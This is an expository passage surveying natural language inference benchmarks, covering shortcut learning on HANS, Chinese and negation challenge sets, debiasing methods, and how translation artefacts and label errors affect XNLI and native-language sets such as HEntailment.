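McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN follows the sentence's grammatical tree. The fourth, the base version of BERT, was the only one they fine-tuned from a pre-trained network. HANS has only two labels because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart on many of its pairs. They therefore counted a model's answer of either neutral or contradiction as "not entailed". The table gives accuracy in percent.

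| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT's accuracy over the whole of HANS works out at 55%. The model answered "entailment" almost every time, but the overall figure alone could be mistaken for the result of guessing. Scores on challenge sets therefore need to be split by correct label.

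BERT's failure rate also varied with sentence structure. It correctly rejected 39% of the pairs in which the premise joins two people with "and" and the hypothesis has one of them acting on the other. It rejected none of the pairs in which the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, since other researchers had found that it matched verbs to their subjects well. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the examples in MultiNLI had not made clear how that information affects entailment.

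These results date from 2019, but the same training method still produces them. BERT-base, fine-tuned in the ordinary way for *UNMASK* (2026), scored 52% on HANS. Much larger models do better. The best of the Llama and Mistral models that Madaan and colleagues tested in 2024 scored well above 70% with solved examples in the prompt. Size and training both mattered, since a Llama-style model with 8 billion parameters that they trained from scratch was still at chance on HANS after 2 trillion tokens. It was also at chance on MultiNLI and SNLI, so it had not yet learned the task, and its HANS score is not evidence of a shortcut.

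### Chinese versions of the tests

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, built 17 new Chinese data sets to see whether a multilingual encoder fine-tuned on English can do well on such tests in another language. The four groups of data sets are a Chinese version of HANS, stress tests that alter existing pairs, diagnostics that linguists wrote by hand, and logic problems generated from templates. The researchers compared XLM-R large with a large Chinese-only RoBERTa. Each score below is an average over five runs.

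| Group of tests | Chinese RoBERTa, best training set | XLM-R, MultiNLI only | XLM-R, four English sets | XLM-R, four English sets plus OCNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HANS | 71.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| Stress tests | 71.0 | 67.9 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Diagnostics | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Logic problems | 51.1 | 49.1 | 55.4 | 58.0 |

The four English sets hold 1.3 million pairs, and OCNLI has 50,000 pairs written in Chinese from the start. Hu and colleagues report that cross-lingual models matched or beat Chinese ones in three of the four groups. That is true of XLM-R when it is trained on all the English data. When trained on MultiNLI alone, XLM-R leads in only one group, so part of its advantage comes from having three times as many training pairs. A fairer comparison trains the Chinese model on a machine translation of MultiNLI, which gives scores of 60.8, 66.2, 67.7 and 50.6.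 XLM-R, trained on the English originals, beats it in three of the four groups.

Overall accuracy on the Chinese HANS set can mislead because the accuracies for each label imply that only about 28% of its 1,941 pairs are entailments. A program that never predicted "entailment" would therefore score about 72%, slightly more than either the best Chinese model or XLM-R with English data. On the non-entailed pairs alone, those two models scored 60.9% and 57.8%. Both scores are far above BERT's 12% on the English set, but the templates differ and the two models are larger than BERT. The majority vote of five Chinese speakers matched the gold label on 98% of a sample.

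Two of the stress tests work best as a pair. One replaces a word of the premise with a synonym, giving an entailment, and the other uses an antonym, giving a contradiction. Premise and hypothesis are nearly identical in both, so a model that relied on overlap alone would score 100% on synonyms and 0% on antonyms, and so a near-perfect synonym score is not evidence of understanding on its own. XLM-R trained on MultiNLI scored 99% on synonyms and 66% on antonyms. The Chinese model trained on 50,000 machine-translated pairs scored nearly 100% and 43%.

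Another stress test appends an irrelevant true statement, such as "and true is not false", to one of the texts. XLM-R trained on MultiNLI scored 76% when the addition was in the premise and 55% when it was in the hypothesis. Including a negation in the addition changed accuracy by only about a point. The extra words themselves seem to lower accuracy, presumably because they reduce the overlap between the texts and make the hypothesis look neutral.

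Researchers can also remove word overlap by mixing languages, since an English premise and a Chinese hypothesis share almost no words. Rajaee and Monz (2024) tested multilingual models on mixed-language examples and concluded that much of the models' high zero-shot performance comes from factors that require no transfer of linguistic knowledge.

Some of Hu and colleagues' results are hard to explain by overlap. XLM-R fine-tuned only on English scored 74% on four-character Chinese idioms, where one hypothesis gives the figurative meaning and the others rest on the literal one. The best Chinese model scored 68%. XLM-R also did better on sentences that leave out a subject or object, which Chinese allows when the context makes it clear. English training pairs contain neither these idioms nor such omissions, so the knowledge of Chinese must come from pre-training.

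Quantifiers and monotonicity were much harder. In one quantifier problem, the premise says that somebody has been to every place and hugged every person, and the hypothesis says that one named person has not hugged another, which the premise leaves open. XLM-R trained on all the English data scored 36% on the quantifier problems, about chance for three labels, compared with 92% on problems that involve counting names. Monotonicity concerns whether a word can be replaced with a more general or a more specific one. Dancing entails moving, but negation reverses the direction, so not moving entails not dancing. No model scored above 66% on the hand-written monotonicity pairs with any training set.

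### Removing a negation in five languages

As the previous section described, a word such as "not" in the hypothesis signals contradiction in every XNLI language. Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, tested whether a model treats negation as more than that signal. They took XNLI test pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, French and Chinese, removed one negation from each, repaired the grammar by hand and labelled the new pairs.

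Adding or removing "not" in the premise changes the label in some pairs. "My grandfather was not a nice man" contradicts the hypothesis that he was the nicest guy you'll ever meet, but without "not" the label becomes neutral. In other pairs the label stays the same. For example, a premise about whether the rabbis were impressed by the signs implies that they saw them, with or without "not". A model that ignores negation fails on the first kind of pair, and a model that treats any negation as a sign of contradiction fails on the second.

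Hartmann and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on English MultiNLI. The table shows the percentage of pairs that mBERT still labelled correctly after the edit, counting only pairs it had labelled correctly in their original version.

| Label before and after the edit | English | Bulgarian | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, then entailment | 70 | 63 | 64 | 72 | 41 |
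| Entailment, then contradiction | 77 | 68 | 70 | 73 | 40 |
| Contradiction, then neutral | 48 | 47 | 34 | 38 | 34 |
| Neutral, then contradiction | 72 | 35 | 23 | 50 | 27 |
| Contradiction both times | 85 | 76 | 80 | 67 | 73 |

mBERT responds to negation, but often in the wrong way. When removing "not" changed a pair from contradiction to neutral, its prediction often switched to entailment, as if removing the word always reversed the answer. On pairs that remained contradictions, it did worse in the four other languages than in English, which suggests that it relies more on negation in languages where it has had no labelled examples.

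Some of the correct answers were lucky, because about 29% of the edited pairs still had a negation in only one text, which is itself a clue to contradiction. Without those pairs, accuracy on entailments that became contradictions fell from 77% to 65% in English and from 68% to 32% in Bulgarian. The samples are small (32% appears to be 7 out of 22 pairs), so the size of the Bulgarian fall is uncertain.

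Newer models can still fail on negation when they must also handle another difficulty. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) describes controlled tests of seven open-weight language models of similar size. Three of them, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B, scored above 85% on every test. The other four scored below 60% when the two sentences were about different events, where a model has to notice the mismatch before it compares positive with negative. All seven are small by 2026 standards, but the three high scores show that models of this size can solve the problem.

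### Failures that depend on the run

Two copies of a model with nearly the same ordinary accuracy can behave differently on a challenge set. In the BERT runs reported in *UNMASK*, the spread across runs was 0.2 points on MultiNLI, but 9.8 points around an average of 9.5% on HANS pairs with full overlap and no entailment. MultiNLI contains so few pairs of this kind that the training loss barely differs between a copy that handles them and one that does not, so chance determines which one training produces. Comparing models on such a set therefore requires many runs. Diender (2023), for example, compared thirty copies of RoBERTa with a hundred of BERT, where copies of the same model differed only in their random seed.

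Tikhonova, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) extended this question to French, German and Swedish in *Ad astra or astray*, creating six new entailment and diagnostic sets. They fine-tuned mBERT repeatedly under the same set-up. Its results were unstable on pairs that depend on word meaning, logic or who did what to whom, and it had trouble learning monotonicity, negation, numbers and symmetry. One run passing a diagnostic in Swedish is therefore weak evidence that another run will pass it.

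### Pairs written to fool a model

HANS can only expose shortcuts that its designers thought of. In adversarial collection, the people who write the pairs look for shortcuts by trying to fool a model. For ANLI (Adversarial NLI), a writer received a premise and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and immediately saw how a model labelled it. If the model was wrong and other people confirmed the writer's label, the pair went into the test set. The collection ran for three rounds, each with a stronger model, and Madaan and colleagues describe the third as the hardest.

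Keeping only the examples that fool a particular model makes scores on the test depend on that model. Suppose writers produce 1,000 examples and three models would each label 800 of them correctly. The test keeps the 200 that model A gets wrong, so model A scores 0%. Model B, which resembles A, shares 120 of its errors and scores 40%. Model C, which was trained differently, shares only 40 and scores 80%. All three are equally accurate on the full 1,000 examples, but their test scores are far apart. A low ANLI score shows that a model shares weaknesses with the models used for collection, and a high score may partly show that its weaknesses are different.

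The selection also concentrates mistakes in the labels. If 20 of the 1,000 attempts have a wrong target label and model A answers them correctly, all 20 count as having fooled it. They make up 2% of the attempts but 10% of the pairs kept, which is why the second check matters.

### Training against a shortcut

The most direct remedy is to add examples to the training data on which the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size. In half of them the premise did not entail the hypothesis, so the number of counterexamples rose from 261 to more than 15,000. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Decomposable Attention, which cannot represent word order, fell from 72.4% to 66.0% on MultiNLI. Counterfactual examples apply the same idea to ordinary sentences. Somebody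 edits an existing pair just enough to change its label, as Hartmann and colleagues did for their test, and the model trains on both versions.

Filtering deletes training pairs that a shortcut already solves. To balance full-overlap pairs in MultiNLI, developers would have to delete about 1,900 of the 2,158 entailed ones. This would remove only half a percent of the data, but it would leave the model with about 500 full-overlap pairs from which to learn the difference between entailed and non-entailed ones. Deleting easy pairs can also make a clue point to the opposite label instead of removing it, as the earlier example with "not" showed.

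A third approach keeps all the data and changes how much each pair counts. Developers first train a deliberately biased model that sees only the suspected shortcuts. In a product of experts, they then multiply its probabilities $b_k$ by the main model's probabilities $p_k$ during training,

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j} ,$$

and compute the loss from $\hat{p}$. Suppose the main model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the biased model gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the gold label is entailment, the combined probability is 0.92 and the loss is only 0.08, so the main model learns little from a pair that the shortcut already solves. If the gold label is neutral, the combined probability is 0.04 and the loss is 3.3, compared with 1.2 for the main model alone. Developers discard the biased model after training.

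*UNMASK* gives results for BERT with several ways of finding the shortcuts:

| Source of the suspected shortcuts | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS, full overlap and no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 84.6 | 52.4 | 9.5 |
| Single words associated with a label | 84.0 | 60.5 | 40.1 |
| Patterns that a language model proposes | 84.3 | 60.5 | 39.9 |
| The paper's own method | 83.7 | 63.8 | 54.3 |

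The paper's method also covers patterns across both texts, such as the ratio of their lengths, and tests them statistically. Its 54.3% is an average of three runs with a spread of 19 points, so its lead over the simpler methods is uncertain. The trade-off is clearer, since each method lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by less than a point but raised it by at least 30 points on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails. A repaired model would therefore score slightly lower on a leaderboard of ordinary accuracy.

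The evidence that changes to English training data help in other languages comes mainly from experiments that add varied data. When Hu and colleagues trained XLM-R on four English sets, one of them ANLI, instead of MultiNLI alone, its score rose from 66% to 80% on Chinese antonyms and from 51% to 83% on Chinese number problems. Its score rose by only 4 points on non-entailed pairs in the Chinese HANS and fell slightly on the distraction tests. They did not test the added sets separately, so the gains may have little to do with ANLI's adversarial pairs.

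More training data can also undo a gain. Adding a Chinese machine translation of MultiNLI to the four English sets brought the antonym score back to 66%, the same as with MultiNLI alone. Tikhonova and colleagues likewise found that extra English examples could make mBERT more accurate and stable in their three languages, but that the wrong proportion of particular features in those examples could make some runs worse.

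### Odd sentences and quick repairs

Critics can object that challenge sets test strange language. People are unlikely to write "The senators paid in the office danced", and even less likely to end a sentence with "and up is not down", one of the phrases that *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) appends to hypotheses. The objection has some merit, because crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, while three linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers' score was this low even after McCoy and colleagues had excluded more than half of them for failing easy control questions.

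The crowd workers made about as many mistakes on entailed pairs as on the others, so they were not following the shortcut. BERT's worst failures include the plainest sentences in the set, such as the one about the doctor and the lawyer. Odd wording can hardly explain mBERT's errors on the sentences Hartmann and colleagues edited, either. When they had mBERT estimate how probable the words were, the averages differed by at most 0.01 between the original and edited sentences.

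A second objection is that if 30,000 examples can fix the failure, it was only a gap in the training data. To test how well the fix generalised, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty templates and testing on those six. On the left-out templates, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% for non-entailed pairs but fell from 98% to 73% for entailed pairs, so part of what it had learned was to answer "entailment" less often.

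Individual templates show this more clearly. After training without these templates, BERT correctly rejected every pair like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran". But it accepted only 3% of pairs like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran", although it had accepted all of them before that training. With passives, it scored 0% on whichever kind was missing from the training data, apparently because it gave every passive premise the label it had seen with the other kind. On a separate set of comparisons between animals and people, which used different vocabulary, the full repair raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short non-entailed pairs and from 26% to 33% on long ones.

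A failure on HANS therefore shows that the training data did not force the model to use a distinction, though the model may still be able to learn it. If adding training examples fixes the failure, the model had that capacity. Testing it on constructions missing from the added examples, including ones where the old shortcut gives the right answer, helps show whether it has learned a rule or another set of templates.

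## Translated test sets compared with natively written ones

XNLI covers fifteen languages, and in fourteen of them its sentences are professional translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than text people write from scratch, and it keeps traces of the source language's phrasing. Linguists call these features translationese. A model's score on such a test therefore depends partly on the translation.

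Translation can affect the score in three ways. If the translator gets the meaning wrong, the original label may no longer be right, which usually lowers a good model's score. Translation can also leave the label correct but add or remove clues that models use, which can move the score in either direction. Finally, it can raise the scores of models whose training pairs were also translated, because the test text resembles their training text.

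### When the words no longer match

XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, which can reduce the word overlap between them. In an invented example, the premise "The kids were upset about the car" contains every word of the hypothesis "The kids were upset". One translator might write "Los niños estaban disgustados por el coche" for the premise, and another "Los chicos estaban molestos" for the hypothesis. Both translations are fine and the label is still entailment, but only two of the hypothesis's four words now appear in the premise. A model that has learned from MultiNLI to treat high overlap as a sign of entailment is less likely to label the Spanish pair correctly.

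Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, tested whether this matters by changing the training pairs instead of the test set. They machine-translated MultiNLI into Spanish and Finnish, then translated each translation back into English to produce two English paraphrases of the original. They translated premises and hypotheses separately, as XNLI's translators had. They then fine-tuned XLM-R large on each version five times, with different seeds.

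On XNLI's development pairs, zero-shot accuracy averaged 81.0% after training on the original English and between 82.9% and 83.4% after training on the four translated versions. Extra data cannot explain the gain, because every version had the same number of examples. But the translated training pairs might have produced a better model. To check, the researchers needed untranslated test pairs in a language other than English. They knew of none, so they took premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper, a celebrity magazine and an economics forum, and had native speakers write a hypothesis for each label. Professionals then translated the resulting 2,490 pairs into English.

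| Training pairs | XNLI, original English | XNLI, translated Spanish | New set, original Spanish | New set, translated English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| English, back-translated through Spanish | 90.3 | 87.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 |
| English, back-translated through Finnish | 89.7 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 90.2 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
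| Machine-translated Finnish | 90.4 | 87.1 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

Training on translated pairs raised scores by about one to two points when the test set was also translated. On the test set originally written in Spanish, scores changed by -0.2 to +0.4 points, about as much as they vary between seeds.

While building this set, Artetxe and colleagues also inspected XNLI's files and report that its gold label is the one the writer was asked to write for, not the majority of five votes that the XNLI paper describes. The three labels are exactly balanced, which fits this finding. An XNLI gold label may therefore reflect one person's intention even when the other annotators disagreed.

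More than half of the 2.2-point gain from training on back-translated pairs came from correcting a shortage of entailment predictions. Each label applies to a third of the development pairs. After training on original English, XLM-R predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones, where it predicted neutral too often. After training on pairs back-translated through Finnish, it predicted entailment for 33.1% of the translated pairs. The researchers then adjusted each model's outputs so that it predicted every label a third of the time. This raised average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4% for the model trained on original English, but only from 83.2% to 83.3% for the one trained on back-translated pairs, which reduced the gap between them to 0.9 points. The adjustment uses knowledge of the test labels, so it helps diagnose the problem but isn't a fair way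 to improve the score.

The retrained models were not better at inference in general. Back-translation through Finnish raised XLM-R's accuracy from 67.3% to 76.7% on an English stress test for reliance on word overlap, but lowered it from 78.4% to 60.6% on antonyms. Presumably the training data contained so many pairs in which a word was swapped for a near-equivalent that the model learned to give a changed word less weight.

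### What happened to earlier claims about transfer

English is the only XNLI language in which the test pairs are original, so the difference between a model's English score and its score in another language includes accuracy lost through translation as well as through transfer. Researchers had usually attributed the whole difference to transfer.

The table above allows a rough separation of the two. Suppose that working in Spanish instead of English costs XLM-R $c$ points, and that working on translated instead of original text costs $t$ points. On XNLI the Spanish pairs carry both costs, so

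$$c + t = 90.5 - 85.5 = 5.0 .$$

On the new set the Spanish is original and the English is the translation, so

$$t - c = 81.0 - 77.5 = 3.5 .$$

This gives $t = 4.25$ and $c = 0.75$. The calculation assumes that translation lowers accuracy equally in both directions, and Spanish is an easy case for a model fine-tuned on English, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for Swahili. Still, a model fine-tuned only on English did better in Spanish than in English when the questions were originally written in Spanish. Most of the apparent transfer loss in Spanish seems to come from translation.

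Translate-train is usually explained as letting the model learn the task in the language of the test, but having translated training text seems to matter more than having it in the right language. Training on pairs machine-translated into Finnish gave 87.1% accuracy on the translated Spanish test and 81.1% on the original one, almost as high as the 87.5% and 81.3% from training on Spanish translations.

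Translate-test had suffered most, because a person translates each test pair out of English and a machine then translates it back. With RoBERTa as the classifier, back-translating the training pairs through Finnish raised average accuracy on the development pairs from 77.7% to 82.3%. On the test pairs, the best version of translate-test scored 0.8 points below the best zero-shot version. Artetxe and colleagues also doubt an earlier claim that replacing parts of the training pairs with translations helps because it enlarges the data. They suggest it helps by reducing the overlap between premise and hypothesis, though they did not rerun the earlier experiment.

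"Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning" describes the effects of translation as artefacts, but concedes that the word could equally apply to the English originals. Models can use the high word overlap between premise and hypothesis that MultiNLI's writers left in the data as a shortcut, and translating the two texts separately weakens it. In that respect the translated parts of XNLI may be a slightly better test than the English part. The effect also depends on how the translators worked. On two question-answering sets whose translators saw the question together with the relevant passage, retraining on translated text brought no clear improvement in zero-shot transfer.

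### Translations that change the label

Lower word overlap leaves the label correct, but some translation errors make it wrong. One English premise in XNLI describes "a pretty scary day", which contradicts the hypothesis that the day was relaxing. The Urdu translator changed "pretty scary" to "beautiful", which removed the contradiction. In a Hindi pair, "they were done speaking" became "they were speaking".

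These examples come from *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* by Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), who wanted to detect such errors without reading every pair. They ran the original English test pairs through Google Translate and compared a model's accuracy on the result with its accuracy on the human translations. The two accuracies should be close if the human translators did well. They also translated both versions back into English. The table shows results for XLM-R fine-tuned on original English pairs.

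| Language | Human translation | Google translation | Human translation, back in English | Google translation, back in English | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.8 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 2.0 |
| French | 83.5 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 2.9 |
| Hindi | 77.2 | 82.1 | 79.2 | 85.1 | 5.9 |
| Urdu | 74.0 | 81.8 | 73.6 | 84.8 | 10.8 |
| Swahili | 72.7 | 77.3 | 71.9 | 83.6 | 10.9 |

The reported gap is the score on Google's round-trip translation minus the better of the two scores based on human translation. For Swahili, the first score is on English text and the second is on Swahili text, so the 10.9-point gap includes any accuracy XLM-R loses by working in Swahili. Comparing scores on text in the same language gives gaps of 4.6 points for Swahili, 4.9 for Hindi and 7.8 for Urdu, against 1.1 for Spanish. The gap is still larger for these three languages than for Spanish, but Swahili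 no longer stands out from Hindi.

The same problem affects the paper's estimate of how much accuracy is lost in cross-lingual transfer. Trained on back-translated pairs, XLM-R scored 89.2% in English and averaged 86.5% on the round-trip translations, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the cross-lingual gap is only 2.7 points. But the round-trip translations are in English, so that figure doesn't measure transfer between languages. On Google's translations into the fourteen other languages, the model averaged 84.7%, a gap of 4.5 points. On the human translations the gap was 7.5 points, so the choice of translation still accounts for a good part of that gap.

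A large gap suggests errors but doesn't prove them. Machine translation tends to be more literal than human translation and may keep more of the overlap between premise and hypothesis, so a model could score higher on it even if both versions were correct. The relabelling that Agrawal and colleagues did next is therefore the stronger evidence. They gave native speakers 200 random pairs in each language, and the new labels matched the original ones for 90.5% of the English pairs, 66.5% of the Hindi pairs and 60% of the Urdu pairs. (The paper calls the differences from English "relative reductions" of 24% and 30.5%, but they are percentage points.) A similar check of English and French when XNLI was created had found almost no loss.

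Native speakers also labelled 200 pairs that Google had translated, and agreed with the original label on 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu. These figures are 13.5 and 11 points higher than those for the human translations. With samples of this size, the Hindi difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the Urdu difference only just exceeds its margin. The human translations are therefore probably worse than Google's in both languages. But 71% is still far below the English figure, so either Google's translations also fail to preserve the relation in many Urdu pairs, or the annotators applied the labels differently.

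XLM-R matched the labels of the human-translated Urdu pairs 74.0% of the time, while native speakers matched them 60%. In Hindi the figures were 77.2% and 66.5%. Clues left by MultiNLI's writers may survive a bad translation, so the model can produce the label the English writer intended even when the Urdu sentences no longer support it. If so, some of the Urdu answers counted as correct for XLM-R are ones a careful reader of Urdu would reject.

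### Translating the test again

Upadhyay and Upadhya (2023), in *XNLI 2.0*, replaced all of XNLI's translations with new ones from Google Translate. An XLM-R base model fine-tuned on English averaged 73.1% on the old test pairs and 76.6% on the new ones. It gained most in Urdu, from 65.0% to 73.7%, and in Hindi, from 68.6% to 75.1%, but less than two points in Greek. They didn't have anyone relabel the new pairs, so it is unclear from the scores alone whether the gains came from corrected errors or easier text.

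They also looked at the machine-translated training pairs that come with XNLI. In Swahili, a sentence about a broken Walkman had turned into "My broke my sasa sasa sasa up up up up up up". Published translate-train scores for Swahili come from models trained partly on data like this.

In their largest experiment, Upadhyay and Upadhya fine-tuned a separate model on each of the fifteen languages. All fourteen models trained on translated pairs had higher averages than the one trained on English, by 1.0 to 2.2 points on the old test and 0.4 to 1.5 on the new one. They conclude that a language such as German can be a better choice for training than English. The Spanish experiment above suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the training pairs in those fourteen languages are translations, as are nearly all the test pairs. This would also explain why even Swahili, for which XLM-R has little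 pre-training text, was a better training language than English.

Other researchers have used machine translation to create tests for languages that had none. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) translated XNLI and three other test sets into 198 languages with NLLB, an open translation model. Where human translations already existed, XLM-R large again scored higher on the machine translations in Urdu (78% against 71%), Hindi (80% against 75%) and Swahili (74% against 70%), but 5 points lower in both Spanish and Chinese. Agrawal and colleagues had also found NLLB poor for Chinese and used another system there. A gap between scores on human and machine translations can therefore come from faults in either translation.

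The paper reports an average score difference between human and machine translations of less than 1.5 points in its introduction and about 2.6 in its results. For XLM-R large on XNLI, the rounded scores give an average of 2.6 points if one ignores the direction of each difference, and 1.0 if gains and losses cancel. The smaller figure is of little use for judging how well a model does in Urdu.

Rajaee and colleagues also report high rank correlations between the two kinds of test, 0.82 for XLM-R on XNLI. These correlations compare rankings of languages for a single model, so a high value means that XLM-R usually does well on machine translations in the same languages in which it does well on human translations. It does not show that a model that beats another on one kind of test would also beat it on the other.

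The wider coverage suggests that XNLI's choice of languages inflates the models' scores. Among languages with little pre-training text, XLM-R averaged 74.4% on those in XNLI and 71.9% on the larger group. In languages absent from its pre-training data, it scored about 18 points above chance. Some of that drop may be due to poor translation, because NLLB's translations are also worst in those languages.

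### A Hebrew set made from Hebrew texts

Better translation can correct a label, but a translated American magazine article will still differ from what a Hebrew speaker would write. Hebrew previously had two entailment sets, both translated from English. HebNLI came from MultiNLI, and LCHAIM came from a smaller set. In November 2026, Keinan and Tsarfaty published HEntailment, which contains 173,460 pairs made from five Hebrew data sets for question answering, summarisation and paraphrase.

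The premise is always an original Hebrew text. For an entailment, the hypothesis comes from material already paired with that text in the older data set. This can be a summary or a paraphrase, which should follow from the original text, or a question and answer that a language model can rewrite as a statement. For a contradiction, a rule edits the entailed hypothesis, for example by swapping a name, changing a number or replacing an adjective with its opposite. A language model then discards edits that are ungrammatical or do not contradict the premise. The researchers dropped six rules, including one that negated verbs, because a classifier could recognise the edited hypotheses without seeing the premise. For a neutral pair, they took a hypothesis written for another document on a similar topic.

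Rules and language models produced most of the labels, and people checked only a sample. Two native speakers labelled 315 test pairs without seeing the automatic labels. They gave the same label to about 84% of the pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.763. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. One annotator disagreed with the automatic label on 17% of the pairs and the other on 11%.

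A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 0.424 on HEntailment and 0.578 on HebNLI, where chance is 0.333 and the margin is 0.036. The difference is real, but it results largely from how Keinan and Tsarfaty built the pairs. The hypotheses under all three labels began as true statements about some document, so their wording should differ little between labels. Comparing a hypothesis with its premise may still reveal clues to the label, since a neutral hypothesis may mention people who do not appear in the premise.

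The fine-tuned models probably found such clues. After training on one of the five sources, decoders reached a macro-F1 between 0.90 and 0.99 on test pairs from that source in all but one case, while the annotators reached 0.82 and 0.89 on their sample. When models match the labels better than native speakers do, they have most likely learned how the set was constructed.

Keinan and Tsarfaty then tested whether training on translated pairs helps a model with natively written ones. They fine-tuned six decoders on 15,000 pairs from HebNLI and compared each model's scores before and after.

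| Decoder | Change in macro-F1 on native pairs | Neutral pairs labelled contradiction, before | The same, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DictaLM 3.0, 1.7 billion parameters | +0.19 | 6% | 30% |
| DictaLM 3.0, 24 billion | +0.08 | 14% | 30% |
| Hebatron | +0.01 | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | -0.26 | 2% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | -0.29 | 3% | 67% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | -0.29 | 3% | 59% |

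The three previously strongest models lost 0.26 to 0.29. Nearly all the loss was on neutral pairs. The models' ability to tell entailment from contradiction fell by only 0.02 to 0.11.

Keinan and Tsarfaty conclude that translated and native data cannot reliably replace each other. That is fair practical advice, but the experiment does not show that translation caused the loss, because HebNLI and HEntailment also differ in what counts as neutral. MultiNLI's writers composed each neutral hypothesis to fit its premise, adding something that might well be true. In HEntailment, the neutral hypothesis describes a similar event from another document, and a reader who assumes both texts describe the same event will often think they conflict. A model trained on HebNLI may have learned to make that assumption. Keinan and Tsarfaty mention a shifted boundary between neutral and contradiction as a possible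 explanation, but say they did not test it.

The Spanish set from 2020 supports this reading. Its writers followed XNLI's procedure, so the labels mean the same thing as in MultiNLI, and training on translated pairs changed XLM-R's score on it by less than half a point. If translationese alone could lower a model's score by 0.29, one would expect at least some of that loss in Spanish.

Transfer in the other direction was uneven too. Fine-tuning on pairs from the two question-answering sources or the paraphrase source raised the decoders' average on HebNLI by 0.06 to 0.08, while one of the summary sources lowered it by 0.11. The five encoders, including XLM-R large, averaged between 0.28 and 0.41 on HebNLI after training on single native sources, which is close to chance. Transfer was weak even between the two translated sets. Training on HebNLI raised the decoders' scores by 0.20 on HebNLI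 but by only 0.07 on LCHAIM, and training on LCHAIM slightly lowered their scores on HebNLI. Any two entailment sets may therefore transfer badly, whatever language they were originally written in.

### What "native" and "translated" cover

Two data sets that are both called native, or both called translated, can be quite different. OCNLI is native throughout, and IndoNLI and ViNLI start from Indonesian and Vietnamese texts. IndicXNLI, for Indian languages, is a translation, while the Basque XNLIeu is mostly a corrected translation.

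AmericasNLI was translated from XNLI's Spanish version, which was itself translated from English. Any error in the English-to-Spanish translation carries over into all ten languages, along with the label given to the English original. The best method's average of 49.1% shows that XLM-R can do little in these languages, but the figure is not a precise measure of its ability.

By contrast, *SEA-NLI* contains 2,160 pairs about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries. Some pairs require local knowledge. For example, the premise that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall contradicts the hypothesis that he bought a bedding item, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. Native speakers checked every pair and changed 8.9% of the labels. But GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences, in English and in the regional language, so the subject matter and checking are more native than the prose.

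Seventeen models averaged a weighted F1 of 81.9 on the set's normal pairs in the regional languages and 70.3 on its hard pairs. The selection process lowers both figures, because the developers kept only pairs that two classifiers, one based on word counts and the other an encoder trained for entailment, had mislabelled. Just 2% of the generated pairs passed at the first attempt, and the hard pairs are ones that GPT-5.2 had to rewrite until they passed. As with ANLI, scores depend partly on how closely a model resembles the filter, so the average of 70.3 is not evidence that models are ten points worse at Southeast Asian inference than at the kind XNLI tests.

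### Whether rankings survive

Developers often use a benchmark only to choose between models. If translation lowered every model's score by the same amount, the choice would not change. Three studies from 2026 examine this for other benchmarks, mostly with translations of MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, marked errors in translated exam and arithmetic questions and compared them with eight models' answers to those questions. In one Danish question, "shorter distance" had become "shorter time". Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had at least one error, after allowing for whether they could answer the English version. GPT-5.2, the annotating model that agreed best with professional translators,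 found errors in 63% of the translations, which implies an overall accuracy loss of about 4 points.

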